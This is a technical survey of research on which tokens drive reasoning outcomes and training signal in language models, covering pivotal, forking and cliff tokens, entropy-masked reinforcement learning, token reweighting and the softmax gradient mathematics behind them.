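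Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Lowering the temperature can hardly affect a choice that is already 99.9% certain, but raising it to 2 would make a thousand such choices produce about 30 unlikely tokens instead of one. The text then turns into nonsense, which shows that the model's confident choices matter a great deal, even though it usually gets them right. The test also changes all the forking tokens at once, so it can't show which of them affect the answer.

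### Measuring whether a position is pivotal

A more direct test is to stop a response after a given token, generate many continuations and measure what fraction reach the right answer. This fraction estimates the probability of success from that point. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) introduced the term "pivotal token" for a token that sharply changes this probability.

The report illustrates the idea with GPT-4o's solution to a mathematics problem that the model solved 31% of the time. The phi-4 team generated 529 independent completions after each token. Success became likely once the model wrote "negative", a token to which it had given a probability of 0.31. A later token with a probability of 0.12 lowered the chance of success. Many tokens with lower probabilities made little difference.

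Wang and colleagues' entropy cut-off would have selected only the first of these two choices. There, the model gave its preferred token, "product", a probability of 0.66, and the entropy was at least 0.74 nats, just above the cut-off. At the second choice, the preferred token had a probability of 0.88 and the entropy was about 0.37 nats. The comparison is rough because the cut-off comes from a different model.

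Generating hundreds of completions after every token takes a lot of compute, so "Phi-4 Technical Report" searches for pivotal tokens by repeatedly splitting a response. The procedure measures the probability of success at both ends of a segment. If the two probabilities are close, it discards the segment. Otherwise it splits the segment and repeats the test on each part until only single tokens remain. It can miss pivotal tokens in a segment where a rise and a fall in the probability cancel out. The tokens it finds are often not mistakes. In one example, two ways of clearing fractions from an equation were equally valid, but the model was more likely to finish correctly after one of them.

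Whether a token is pivotal also depends on which model finishes the response and how success is measured. *Reject Only Critical Tokens* (2025) makes this explicit for speculative decoding, in which a fast model drafts tokens and a larger model checks them. It defines a pivot token as a drafted token that lowers the expected score of the larger model's continuations, and proposes accepting all other drafted tokens, even where the models disagree. A position where two models disagree is therefore worth testing, but may not be pivotal.

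Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, used "forking token" for a token whose replacement leads to a very different outcome. Wang and colleagues later defined the term by entropy alone. Bigelow and colleagues took one GPT-3.5 response to each of about 30 questions in seven tasks. At every position, they tried up to ten alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5%, generated 30 continuations from each and recorded the final answers. They then used a statistical model to look for abrupt changes in the distribution of answers along the response.

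At least one abrupt change occurred in 63% of responses for joining the last letters of names, 43% for multiple-choice questions from many subjects, 27% for grade-school word problems, 7% for stories and none for tracking coin flips. Some changes came where a reader would expect them. In a question about an actress born on a certain date, the correct answer remained the most likely until the model wrote another actress's name. Others were more surprising, as in a word problem about electricity use where the distribution of final answers depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or "by".

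Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance of generating a response without ever sampling an alternative token that leads to very different answers. This chance averaged between 0.13 and 0.33, depending on the task. Small chances of a different outcome accumulated along the response even where no single position stood out. This gives some independent support to the gradual curves from cross-sampling, although the study used GPT-3.5, an old model, and far fewer questions per task than a normal benchmark.

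Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, looked for the token at which a wrong solution becomes unrecoverable. They took 200 wrong solutions by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and generated 64 continuations after each token. They defined the critical token as the first one after which no continuation succeeded, provided that fewer than 5% succeeded from every later token. When they blocked that token and made the model choose a different one, about 30% of single attempts reached the right answer, and with 64 attempts the model solved over 90% of the problems.

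The critical token differed from the mistake that human annotators had marked in 65% of solutions to grade-school problems and 87% of solutions to harder ones. Part of the improvement from 0% to 30% comes from the definition, because Lin and colleagues chose tokens after which no continuation succeeded. Most of the drop in success probability may also have happened before the critical token. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) identifies critical tokens by a different method and reports that replacing them in 100 wrong solutions to competition problems improved accuracy significantly more than replacing random tokens.

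Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for the drop itself. They took one response from each of seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to each of 230 problems, and generated 64 continuations after every token. A token counts as a cliff if the estimated success probability $\hat{s}$ falls by more than a margin that allows for sampling noise:

$$\hat{s}_{t-1}-\hat{s}_t > 0.1 + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}_t$$

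where $\mathrm{SE}_t$ is the standard error of the difference. In practice the fall has to be at least 0.18.

Ko and colleagues then generated new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff in each wrong answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60% of the continuations from before the cliff succeeded, compared with 23% from after it. The new samples matter because a drop selected for its size usually looks smaller when measured again.

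Of the 358 responses with a cliff, 32.4% still ended in the right answer. In one, the success probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at the first cliff and from 0.44 to 0.16 at the second, then recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic. This helps to explain why cross-sampling needs many swaps, since a model can recover from a bad choice or make a mistake after a good one.

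### Uncertain positions that are not pivotal

The cliff data suggest that most high-entropy positions had no sharp effect on the answer. Between 22% and 36% of each model's tokens came at positions with an entropy above 0.056 nats, Ko and colleagues' threshold for uncertainty, but only 358 of the 1,610 responses contained any cliff. The true number of pivotal positions is higher, though still a minority of the uncertain ones, because Ko and colleagues count only falls in the success probability, and a model that is already likely to fail has little room for one.

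Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, dealt with interchangeable wording by resampling whole sentences. They studied 20 responses by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to ten hard mathematics problems. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that restarted just before it. Replacing a sentence with a paraphrase would reveal little about its importance, so they kept only replacements with a different meaning, as judged by a model that represents sentences as vectors. They then measured the KL divergence between the two sets of final answers.

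By this measure, sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt and backtracked mattered more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. But calculations changed the answer most when Bogdan and colleagues used an older method, interrupting the model after each sentence and making it answer at once. The rankings differ because a calculation can be necessary for the answer and still be predictable from the plan, so a model that hasn't yet written it will usually do so later.

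Planning and backtracking sentences often contain the kind of words that Wang and colleagues found at high-entropy positions, such as "suppose" and "wait". The two findings are consistent, but Bogdan and colleagues studied whole sentences, and a sentence that changes the answer can contain twenty tokens that have no effect on it.

High divergence is also an imperfect guide to which tokens matter. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) examines distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's predictions on the student's own text. It tests 200 kinds of token at which the student kept disagreeing with the teacher. Seven showed a statistically significant effect on a mathematics benchmark, and three on a test of following instructions. None of the ten remained significant after correction for the number of tests, although all ten effects were in the same direction. Entropy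 did not predict which tokens had an effect. These findings don't contradict the cross-sampling results, because they concern disagreements with a teacher and are averaged over all occurrences of a token.

### Pivotal positions that are not uncertain

Suppose a model is 99.9% certain of a token that nearly always leads to failure, and another token at that position would nearly always have led to success. The position is pivotal although its entropy is close to zero. Methods that look for sudden changes along a response can't find it. If the model gives the chosen token a probability $p$, the success probability before that token is an average:

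$$s_{t-1} = p\,s_t + (1-p)\,s'_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the success probability after the chosen token and $s'_t$ is the average after all the others. The fall at the chosen token is therefore $(1-p)(s'_t - s_t)$, which can't be larger than $1-p$. For a token with a probability of 99.9%, the fall is at most 0.001, even if every alternative would have led to success. A fall of 0.18 is possible only if the model gave the token a probability of at most 82%.

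In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko and colleagues call a cliff deterministic if the token was the model's first choice and the entropy was below 0.056 nats, which requires a probability above 99%. The share of cliffs in this class ranges from 9% for the smallest Llama model to 48% for Qwen3-8B. But because the token's probability is above 99%, the true fall can't exceed 0.01, far below the 0.18 needed to count as a cliff. Nearly all of these cases must be sampling noise or a side effect of how the continuations restart.

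Noise alone could produce many of these cliffs. If the true success probability stays at 50%, two estimates from 64 continuations each will differ enough to register a cliff about 0.3% of the time. Consistent with this, when Ko and colleagues trained models on individual cliffs, the deterministic ones improved accuracy less than the others did. The figures therefore provide little evidence for or against the idea that confident choices cause failures, because the method could not have detected such failures. The same limit applies to the phi-4 search. Bigelow and colleagues did force alternatives, but only those with a probability of at least 5%, which excludes every alternative to a near-certain token.

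*Beyond the Fork* (Cui, 2025), a student's blog post, offers some informal evidence of confident errors. It compares a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a stronger one on over 300,000 tokens of hard mathematics, and describes a cluster of tokens where the smaller model put nearly all its probability on one choice but the stronger model's predictions were very different. These "silent errors" were more common in wrong answers. But the tokens that scored highest were largely formatting, such as line breaks and the marks that open an equation, so much of the difference could be stylistic. Cui did not replace the tokens to see whether the answers changed.

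To test a confident choice, researchers have to force the model to take a different token. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that starts from correct responses in which the model always took its most probable token. At each position, the method substitutes the second most probable token, then the third and so on, and lets the model finish each time. It counts the original token as critical if every reasonable alternative leads to a wrong answer. This can detect a pivotal token however confident the model was, but each alternative gets only one continuation, and another might have reached the correct answer.

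A near-certain refusal is hard to study for the same reason as a near-certain step in a proof. Ordinary resampling would produce the refusal almost every time, so it would show almost nothing about what the model would write after a different opening.

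## Training runs that update only some tokens

Researchers can swap or force tokens to test a finished model. They can also intervene during training by letting only some tokens contribute to the update and checking whether the model still learns. If it does, those tokens provided enough learning signal.

### Learning from the most uncertain fifth

Wang and colleagues trained the base versions of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B with DAPO in two ways. One run used every token, as usual. The other kept only the forking tokens, by multiplying each token's term in the objective by a switch:

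$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_i\sum_t \mathbb{1}[H_{i,t}\ge\tau]\,L_{i,t}\right]$$

Here $L_{i,t}$ is the token's clipped value, as in GRPO but without the KL penalty. The switch $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when a token's entropy reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The program resets $\tau$ for each batch so that 20% of the batch's tokens pass. The share that passes in a single response can therefore be higher or lower than 20%, depending on how many uncertain steps it contains. The entropy comes from the model being trained, so as entropy falls at some positions during training, other positions replace them in the selection.

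Both runs used the same set of about 17,000 mathematics problems and DAPO's usual clipping limits, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. Neither used a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. The model took 16 gradient steps on each batch of responses, so every step after the first trained on responses from an earlier version of the model. One explanation of the results starts from this mismatch.

Wang and colleagues then had each model answer every question in six sets of mathematics problems 16 times.

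| Base model | Tokens in the loss | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six sets | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | All | 55.83% | 45.63% | 66.59% | 5,849 |
| Qwen3-32B | Top 20% | 63.54% | 56.67% | 70.69% | 7,227 |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 45.21% | 38.13% | 61.40% | 4,752 |
| Qwen3-14B | Top 20% | 50.42% | 42.92% | 64.39% | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-8B | All | 33.33% | 25.42% | 53.71% | 4,022 |
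| Qwen3-8B | Top 20% | 34.58% | 26.25% | 54.23% | 5,508 |

The largest model scored 7.71 points higher on AIME 2024 and 11.04 points higher on AIME 2025 when training ignored four-fifths of its tokens than when it used all of them. The 14B model gained 5.21 and 4.79 points. The 8B model did about equally well with both methods, though slightly worse on one of the six benchmarks when tokens were ignored. Each AIME competition has only 30 problems, so a gain of 11 points is about three problems. The results give a single score for each benchmark, with no measure of spread across repeated training runs.

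Masking made responses longer at every model size, which complicates the comparison because extra length can itself improve accuracy. When Wang and colleagues raised the response limit to 29,696 tokens and continued training the masked 32B model, its AIME 2024 score rose from 63.54% to 68.12%. But length doesn't explain the whole pattern. The 8B model's responses grew by 37% with an average accuracy gain of half a point, while the 32B model had the biggest accuracy gain and the smallest proportional increase in length, 24%.

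### Other fractions, and the other 80%

The 8B model performed about the same when trained on 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens. For the two larger models, cutting the share from 20% to 10% reduced performance slightly, and raising it to 100% reduced performance markedly.

Training on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy gave much worse results. Wang and colleagues conclude that low-entropy tokens contribute little to reasoning and may hinder it. But their discussion of this run cites only the 8B model, the one that gained almost nothing from dropping those tokens. The run therefore supports the claim that low-entropy tokens teach a model little by themselves, but doesn't show that they do harm when the model also trains on the other tokens.

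They suggest that training on the forks helps because it keeps the model exploring different lines of reasoning, and that a small model lacks the capacity to benefit. Average entropy was highest when they kept the top 20% of tokens. It was lower from early in training when they kept 10%, 50% or all of them, and lowest when they kept only the bottom 80%. The evidence is a correlation between entropy and scores across a handful of runs.

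The highest-entropy fifth of the tokens carries far more than a fifth of the training signal, which helps explain why training on it alone is enough. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo et al., 2025) shows that the gradient a single token produces at the model's internal activations is roughly proportional to $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. This factor is 0.5 at a 50/50 choice and averages 0.002 at a 99.9/0.1 choice, so about 250 positions of the second kind produce as much gradient as one of the first. Over half of the positions in Qwen3-8B's text were at least about as certain as 99.9/0.1, and dropping them removes little of the gradient. This does not explain why training on a fifth of the tokens works better than training on all of them.

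### Damping the improbable tokens

Yang and colleagues drew a seemingly opposite practical lesson, that if improbable tokens produce the largest gradients, they may interfere with learning on the other tokens. To check, they sorted the tokens in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's responses during GRPO training into four bands by probability. An update should raise the probabilities of tokens from successful responses, but among those tokens with a probability above 0.75, it did so for slightly fewer than half.

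They proposed two remedies. Advantage Reweighting shrinks the advantage of improbable tokens:

$$A'_{i,t} = \big[\alpha\,\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}) + (1-\alpha)\big]A_{i,t}$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, a token with a probability of 0.01 keeps 70% of its advantage, and one with a probability of 0.9 keeps 97%. The other remedy, Low-Probability Token Isolation (Lopti), updates the model twice on each batch. The first pass uses only tokens with a probability of 0.5 or less, and the second uses the rest. If the first pass wrongly lowers the probability of a high-probability token, that token's gradient grows, so the second pass corrects it more strongly.

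The main test was a set of logic puzzles in which the model must work out which of three to seven islanders always tell the truth and which always lie. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, Reweighting raised accuracy by 35.9% relative to the original score, Lopti by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. Yang and colleagues also give absolute scores for REINFORCE++, a related algorithm that subtracts the KL penalty from the reward.

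| Starting model | REINFORCE++ alone | With Reweighting | With Lopti | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 23% | 34% | 29% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | 56% | 67% | 72% | 79% |

Reversing Lopti's order, so that probable tokens were updated first, gave worse results than plain GRPO, and training collapsed after the fourth pass through the data. The reversed version uses the same tokens and the same number of updates, so Lopti's gain doesn't come just from training twice on each batch.

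The gains on mathematics were small. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of problems and averaged its scores over several benchmarks. Reweighting raised the average from 38.98 to 40.01 with the first set and from 39.83 to 41.09 with the second. Lopti raised it to 39.59 and 40.66, and combining the two methods brought no further gain. With the first set, average accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 16.46% to about 14% under either method. These runs set $\alpha$ to only 0.1, so no token lost more than a tenth of its advantage. All the runs also shared one random seed, and a difference of about a point under these conditions could easily be noise.

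### How the two findings fit together

Yang and colleagues also tried leaving the probable tokens out of GRPO's updates, and performance on the puzzles dropped significantly. Wang and colleagues left out most of the probable tokens too, but their models did as well or better.

Part of the conflict disappears when we distinguish the entropy of a position from the probability of the token drawn there. Suppose a position has two options with probabilities of 66% and 34%. Its entropy is 0.64 nats, just below the cut-off for a forking token in Qwen3-8B's text, and a third option that took some of the probability would raise it above the cut-off. The entropy mask would then keep the token whichever option the model drew. A mask that removes tokens with probabilities above 0.5, the threshold Lopti uses, would discard every draw of the most likely option, so the model would learn only from its less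 likely choices.

Both methods also reduce the influence of improbable tokens drawn at low-entropy positions. If the model is 99% certain of one token and happens to draw the 1% alternative, the entropy at that position is only 0.056 nats. The entropy mask removes the drawn token, and Reweighting reduces its weight. Such draws are uncommon, but each one produces a gradient close to the maximum, and many will be mistakes that share an advantage with thousands of unrelated tokens. Both methods may improve training partly by suppressing these tokens. A run that dropped only those tokens would test this.

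The puzzle runs also differed in that they started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, included a weak KL penalty and stopped responses at 4,096 tokens. The words associated with good reasoning differed too. In 4,000 responses to the puzzles, words such as "since" and "because" were associated with higher rewards, while "thus", "therefore" and "assume" were associated with lower ones. Wang and colleagues had found several words from both groups at high-entropy positions, so a word that is typical of a fork is not necessarily worth encouraging.

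### Opposite weightings that both helped

A small experiment in *Sparse but Critical* gives a reason to be careful with all of these gains. Having found that training changes few positions, Meng and colleagues asked whether it would go better if the update concentrated on them. They multiplied each token's advantage by a weight:

$$w_t = 1 + s\left(\sigma(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

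Here $\mathrm{KL}_t$ estimates how far the prediction at that position has moved since the model wrote the current batch, and $s$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ favours tokens whose predictions are changing (a "high-KL boost"), and a negative $\alpha$ favours tokens whose predictions are changing little (a "low-KL boost"). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO three times under each setting.

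| Weighting | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | Average and spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.61% | 18.75% | 75.08% | 42.48 ± 1.35 |
| Low-KL boost | 35.90% | 19.90% | 78.97% | 44.92 ± 0.05 |
| High-KL boost | 36.74% | 20.00% | 78.40% | 45.05 ± 0.79 |

Boosting the high-KL positions, which are the ones that are changing, and boosting the low-KL positions helped by almost the same amount. Either result alone would have seemed to support concentrating learning at the positions that were boosted.

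The KL estimate is never negative, so with a positive $s$ the high-KL setting raises the weight of tokens whose probability has changed, and the low-KL setting lowers it. Tokens whose probability hasn't changed keep a weight of exactly 1 under both settings. At the first step on each batch, no probabilities have changed yet, so the weighting has no effect until the second step.

The gain in both directions could have several causes. Uneven weights may have some general benefit, or the three unweighted runs may have scored low by chance, since their spread of 1.35 points is about half the apparent gain. A third set of runs with random weights would have helped to separate these possibilities. Meng and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic and warn that any benefit may depend on the model and the training method.

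Experiments on FRACT, a method that Hansle Lee worked on, included such controls. FRACT adds a KL penalty at selected tokens. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, placing the same amount of penalty at random gained only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing the selection did 0.7 points worse than plain GRPO. FRACT beat another selective method by 3.7 points at that size. These results are better evidence that the choice of tokens matters than a gain over an untouched baseline would be.

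The 20% experiment only partly meets this standard. Wang and colleagues tested the reverse selection, training on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy, and it clearly failed, but they didn't test a random 20%. If a random 20% also beat full training in the 32B model, the improvement would have more to do with using fewer tokens than with forks. That result would refute the claim that the other tokens hold back a large model, but not the claim that forking tokens are sufficient, which rests on what the model learned with the other tokens masked.

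### Steering entropy at selected positions

Other researchers keep every token in the loss but use entropy to adjust how much each one counts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, add a bonus to the advantage at uncertain positions:

$$A'_t = A_t + \min\left(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\right)$$

The training program treats $H_t$ as a constant, so the bonus only changes the strength of the update for the token that the model wrote and never rewards the model for being uncertain. The cap, with $\kappa = 2$, stops the bonus from changing the sign of the advantage. With the GRPO setting of $\alpha = 0.4$, a 50/50 choice gets a bonus of 0.28. When 4 of 16 responses are correct, this raises the advantage of such a choice from 1.73 to 2.01 in a correct response and from −0.58 to −0.30 in a wrong one. Uncertain choices are therefore reinforced somewhat more in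 correct responses and discouraged about half as much in wrong ones.

Cheng and colleagues tested this with GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B and its mathematics version, and with PPO, the older algorithm GRPO is derived from, on Qwen2.5-7B only. Single-attempt accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 4.3 points. The chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds usually rose too. On AIME 2025, with 256 attempts, it rose from 50.0% to 53.3% for Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and from 43.3% to 56.7% with PPO. For the mathematics version on AIME 2024, it fell from 83.3% to 80.0%.

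The effect on entropy doesn't fit the exploration account well. After 2,000 steps, the model with the bonus had an average entropy of 0.17, half the ordinary run's 0.34. Learning faster at uncertain positions had made the model more certain there. Its responses also became longer, with more of the connecting words and self-checks that Cheng and colleagues count as exploratory. Two methods that emphasise uncertain tokens therefore improved accuracy, but average entropy rose with one and fell with the other, so average entropy during training can't be what the two gains have in common.

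In the same experiments, an ordinary entropy bonus, which rewards the model for uncertainty at any token, was less stable and made entropy spike after step 1,500. It scored lower than the advantage bonus on three of four benchmarks, but higher on AIME 2024 (16.0% against 12.6%). Wang and colleagues expect such problems because a uniform bonus also makes the model less certain of the confident choices that keep the text coherent. They prefer DAPO's higher clipping limit because tokens with high importance ratios tend to be at uncertain positions.

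The clipping limit may also explain a disagreement about how training changes entropy at forking tokens. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) argues that GRPO makes entropy collapse most sharply at the branching tokens that affect whether an answer is correct, and that a KL penalty of ordinary strength only slows the collapse. Wang and colleagues measured a rise in entropy at high-entropy positions, but they trained with the raised limit. When Cheng and colleagues removed the raised limit from their own baseline, entropy fell from 0.34 to 0.03. The two accounts probably describe different training recipes.

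Researchers disagree about where to intervene. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch* (Jang, Lee and Kim, 2026) attributes the collapse of entropy across a whole model to a small set of tokens. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) instead works on whole responses, using a very small fraction of correct ones sampled at an adaptive temperature. It describes entropy bonuses and clipping adjustments as often unstable, with entropy swinging between collapse and explosion. *PAEC* (2026) argues against discarding supposedly non-critical tokens, because some may carry useful information about how entropy should change.

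*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) departs furthest from the 20% experiment. During supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, it masks the tokens with high entropy or high KL divergence, which are roughly the ones that Wang and colleagues keep. The two proposals are compatible because fine-tuning on someone else's text would train the model to imitate that text where it is still uncertain, and the masking is meant to leave those choices open for reinforcement learning to explore. Training can change a great deal at high-entropy positions, but whether that change is desirable depends on where the training signal comes from.

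### Tests outside mathematics and Qwen

Wang and colleagues checked whether the benefit carried over to programming by testing their 32B models, which had trained mostly on mathematics, on a set of coding problems called LiveCodeBench. The models trained on the top 10% or 20% of tokens by entropy outperformed the one trained on all tokens, though the scores varied so much between training steps that the researchers smoothed the curves before comparing them. The masked models' advantage therefore isn't confined to mathematics questions, but the test doesn't show whether masking works when the training itself is on code. The closest evidence on training outside mathematics comes from Yang and colleagues' logic puzzles, where leaving out probable tokens hurt performance.

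Wang and colleagues' test on another model family, using Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, gave only weak evidence. The model solved only about 1% of the training problems and often repeated words early in training, so they fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B, then ran DAPO on the remaining 7,398 problems. The masked version scored higher on AIME 2024 and wrote longer responses, but both versions scored so low that the researchers call the result less convincing than those on Qwen3. The model may also have learned some of its forks from Qwen during fine-tuning.

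Cheng and colleagues also had difficulty with Llama models, which stopped writing out their reasoning within a few iterations of ordinary GRPO or PPO training. The experiments described here therefore provide little evidence about models that don't already reason at length before reinforcement learning.

The mask is easy to try, since the documentation for the training library ms-swift lists the method of Wang and colleagues as an option from version 3.7. But the evidence for the large gains at 14 and 32 billion parameters still comes only from the original team's runs. Establishing how much of the gain is due to the forking tokens would take several seeds at one of those sizes, with a random mask for comparison.

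### Why a masked token can still change

A mask decides which tokens contribute to the gradient. It doesn't decide which predictions the gradient changes, because every position uses the same weights. For one small step of size $\eta$ on a set of kept tokens $M$, ignoring clipping and averaging, the change at any position $s$ is approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(o_s) \approx \eta\sum_{t\in M} A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(o_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(o_s)$$

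The prediction at position $s$ can change even if $s$ is not in $M$. If raising the probability of a kept token changes weights that the prediction at $s$ also depends on, that prediction changes too, in a direction determined by the overlap.

Yang and colleagues applied a single update using only tokens with a probability below 0.25, then measured the change in all four probability bands. The pattern closely matched that of an update using every token. Tokens with a probability above 0.75 changed more in the low-probability update, which excluded them, than in an update that used only them.

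The success of the 20% run shows that gradients at the forking tokens are enough to teach a model mathematics, but not that the model changed only at those tokens. DAPO has no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the model's predictions at the other 80% of positions from changing too. Measuring how much they changed would require the comparison that Meng and colleagues made for ordinary DAPO, this time running the masked model and its base on the same text.

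The same is true of choices that matter for safety. If a model opens a refusal with 99.9% certainty, an entropy mask will almost always leave that opening out of the loss. Updates at uncertain positions elsewhere can still change the refusal's probability, and the reward can't correct that change because the masked token contributes no gradient.

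## Mathematical analysis of which tokens carry the gradient

Confident predictions produce almost no gradient because of how the softmax function works, whether or not the text contains reasoning. This explains part of the gradient concentration that researchers measure in trained models.

### The gradient at one position

Suppose the model draws token $a$ from a distribution with probabilities $p_j$. Policy-gradient training multiplies the response's advantage by the gradient of $\log p_a$. At a temperature of 1, the derivative with respect to each logit $z_j$ is

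$$\frac{\partial \log p_a}{\partial z_j} = \mathbb{1}[j=a] - p_j$$

A positive advantage raises the drawn token's logit in proportion to $1-p_a$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. The squared length of this gradient is $1-2p_a+\sum_j p_j^2$. Averaging over the tokens that the model might draw gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[\lVert\nabla_z \log p_a\rVert^2\big] = 1-2\sum_j p_j^2+\sum_j p_j^2 = 1-\sum_j p_j^2$$

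This is also the chance that two independent draws from the distribution would give different tokens.

| Choice between two tokens | Entropy (nats) | Expected squared gradient | KL from a 0.1 change in log-odds (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.00125 |
| 90/10 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.00045 |
| 99/1 | 0.056 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |
| 99.9/0.1 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.000005 |

The squared length varies widely around its average, depending on which token is drawn. At a 99.9/0.1 choice, drawing the common token gives a squared length of 0.000002, and drawing the rare one gives about 2, four times the value for an even choice. A confident position therefore contributes almost nothing on most draws and a large gradient about once in a thousand.

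The expected squared gradient can't exceed the entropy in nats, because $-\log p$ is never smaller than $1-p$. It is therefore below 0.01 at the half of positions in Qwen3-8B's text where Wang and colleagues found entropy below 0.01 nats. But high entropy doesn't guarantee a large gradient. If one token has a probability of 90% and a hundred others have 0.1% each, the entropy is 0.79 nats, more than that of a coin toss, but the expected squared gradient is only 0.19.

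A long gradient is also not the same as a useful one. Let $A_j$ be the average advantage of responses that continue with token $j$, and $\bar{A}$ the average over all continuations. The expected push on logit $z_j$ is

$$p_j\,(A_j-\bar{A})$$

With two tokens of probability $p$ and $1-p$, this becomes $p(1-p)(A_1-A_2)$ for the first token. If both tokens lead to success equally often, the expected gradient is zero however uncertain the model was, so a large gradient at such a position is only noise. If the choice does affect the outcome, the expected gradient is a quarter of the gap in advantage when the probabilities are 50/50, and about a thousandth of it when they are 99.9/0.1.

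Enough training can still overturn a confident choice. At a position with only two possible tokens, a token that starts at 0.1% takes about 76 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%, and nearly all of that time passes while the token is still rare. This assumes that plain gradient ascent adjusts the two logits directly and that the difference in advantage between the tokens stays constant.

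### How far a small update moves a prediction

Suppose an update adds $\delta_j$ to each logit, changing the distribution from $p$ to $p'$. The KL divergence is exactly

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \log\sum_j p_j e^{\delta_j} - \sum_j p_j\delta_j \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta)$$

Expanding the logarithm to second order gives the approximation, and swapping the two distributions leaves the leading term unchanged. If every logit changes by the same amount, the variance is zero and so is the divergence. For two tokens whose log-odds change by $d$, the divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)d^2$, as in the last column of the table.

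The same change in log-odds produces 250 times less KL divergence when two tokens have probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1% than when they are equally likely. The gap is wider if each position is updated only by its own gradient, because the logits then also change less at the lopsided choice. After one gradient step on one drawn token, with advantages of equal size, the expected KL differs by a factor of about 63,000. Real networks share weights across positions, so the true factor depends on how much an update at one position changes the others.

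The formula applies only to small changes. At a confident position, a small change adds little KL divergence, but the formula greatly underestimates the effect of a large one. Moving a 99.9/0.1 choice to 50/50 gives a KL divergence of 2.76 nats, with the trained model as the first argument, as in the usual penalty. The approximation around the starting distribution would give 0.02.

### How much of the sparsity is arithmetic

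If an update changed the log-odds of every two-way choice by the same small amount, in random directions, divergence would still be near zero at most positions and larger at uncertain ones. Meng and colleagues' finding that over 83% of predictions barely changed under DAPO alone is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning locates the important decisions in a proof. A useful baseline would be a model with random weight changes of the same overall size, or one trained with random rewards. Any concentration of divergence beyond that baseline would need another explanation.

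The gradient formula can't explain everything that Meng and colleagues found. DAPO changed some predictions that the base model had been confident about and left many uncertain ones almost untouched. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same softmax but changed many more positions. This difference is consistent with the formula, because another model's text contains more tokens that the trained model would rarely have sampled, and those tokens have large gradients. The cross-sampling results also concern accuracy, which can't be predicted from a single distribution.

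### From the logits to the weights

A gradient at the logits has to pass back through every layer of the network before it changes any weights. Yang and colleagues derive bounds on what arrives. For token $o$, the gradient $g_\ell$ at the activations of layer $\ell$ satisfies

$$C_\ell\,|w|\sqrt{\tfrac{N}{N-1}}\,\big(1-\pi(o)\big)\ \le\ \lVert g_\ell\rVert\ \le\ D_\ell\,|w|\sqrt{2}\,\big(1-\pi(o)\big)$$

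where $N$ is the vocabulary size and $w$ is the token's weight in the update, usually close to its advantage. $C_\ell$ and $D_\ell$ multiply together the least and greatest amounts by which each later layer can stretch a signal.

Those products can be far apart. If each of 28 layers shrinks a signal by at most 10% and stretches it by at most 10%, the upper bound is about 276 times the lower one, but $1-\pi$ is only 50 times larger for a token drawn at an even choice than for the likely token at a 99/1 choice. The proof therefore allows a confident token to have a larger gradient than an uncertain one. Yang and colleagues' measurements are more persuasive. During training on logic puzzles, the gradient over all the model's weights was roughly proportional to $1-\pi$.

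*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* compares the gradients from different groups of tokens with the full gradient. In each layer, it takes the 128 strongest directions of each gradient and averages the angles between the two sets. An average of 0° means the directions coincide, and 90° means they are perpendicular.

| Tokens in the update | Size relative to full gradient | Mean angle to full gradient |
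|---|---|---|
| Probability below 0.2 | 409% | 27.8° |
| Probability above 0.8 | 50% | 42.9° |
| High entropy | 340% | 44.2° |
| Positive advantage | 122% | 40.5° |
| Negative advantage | 92% | 28.0° |

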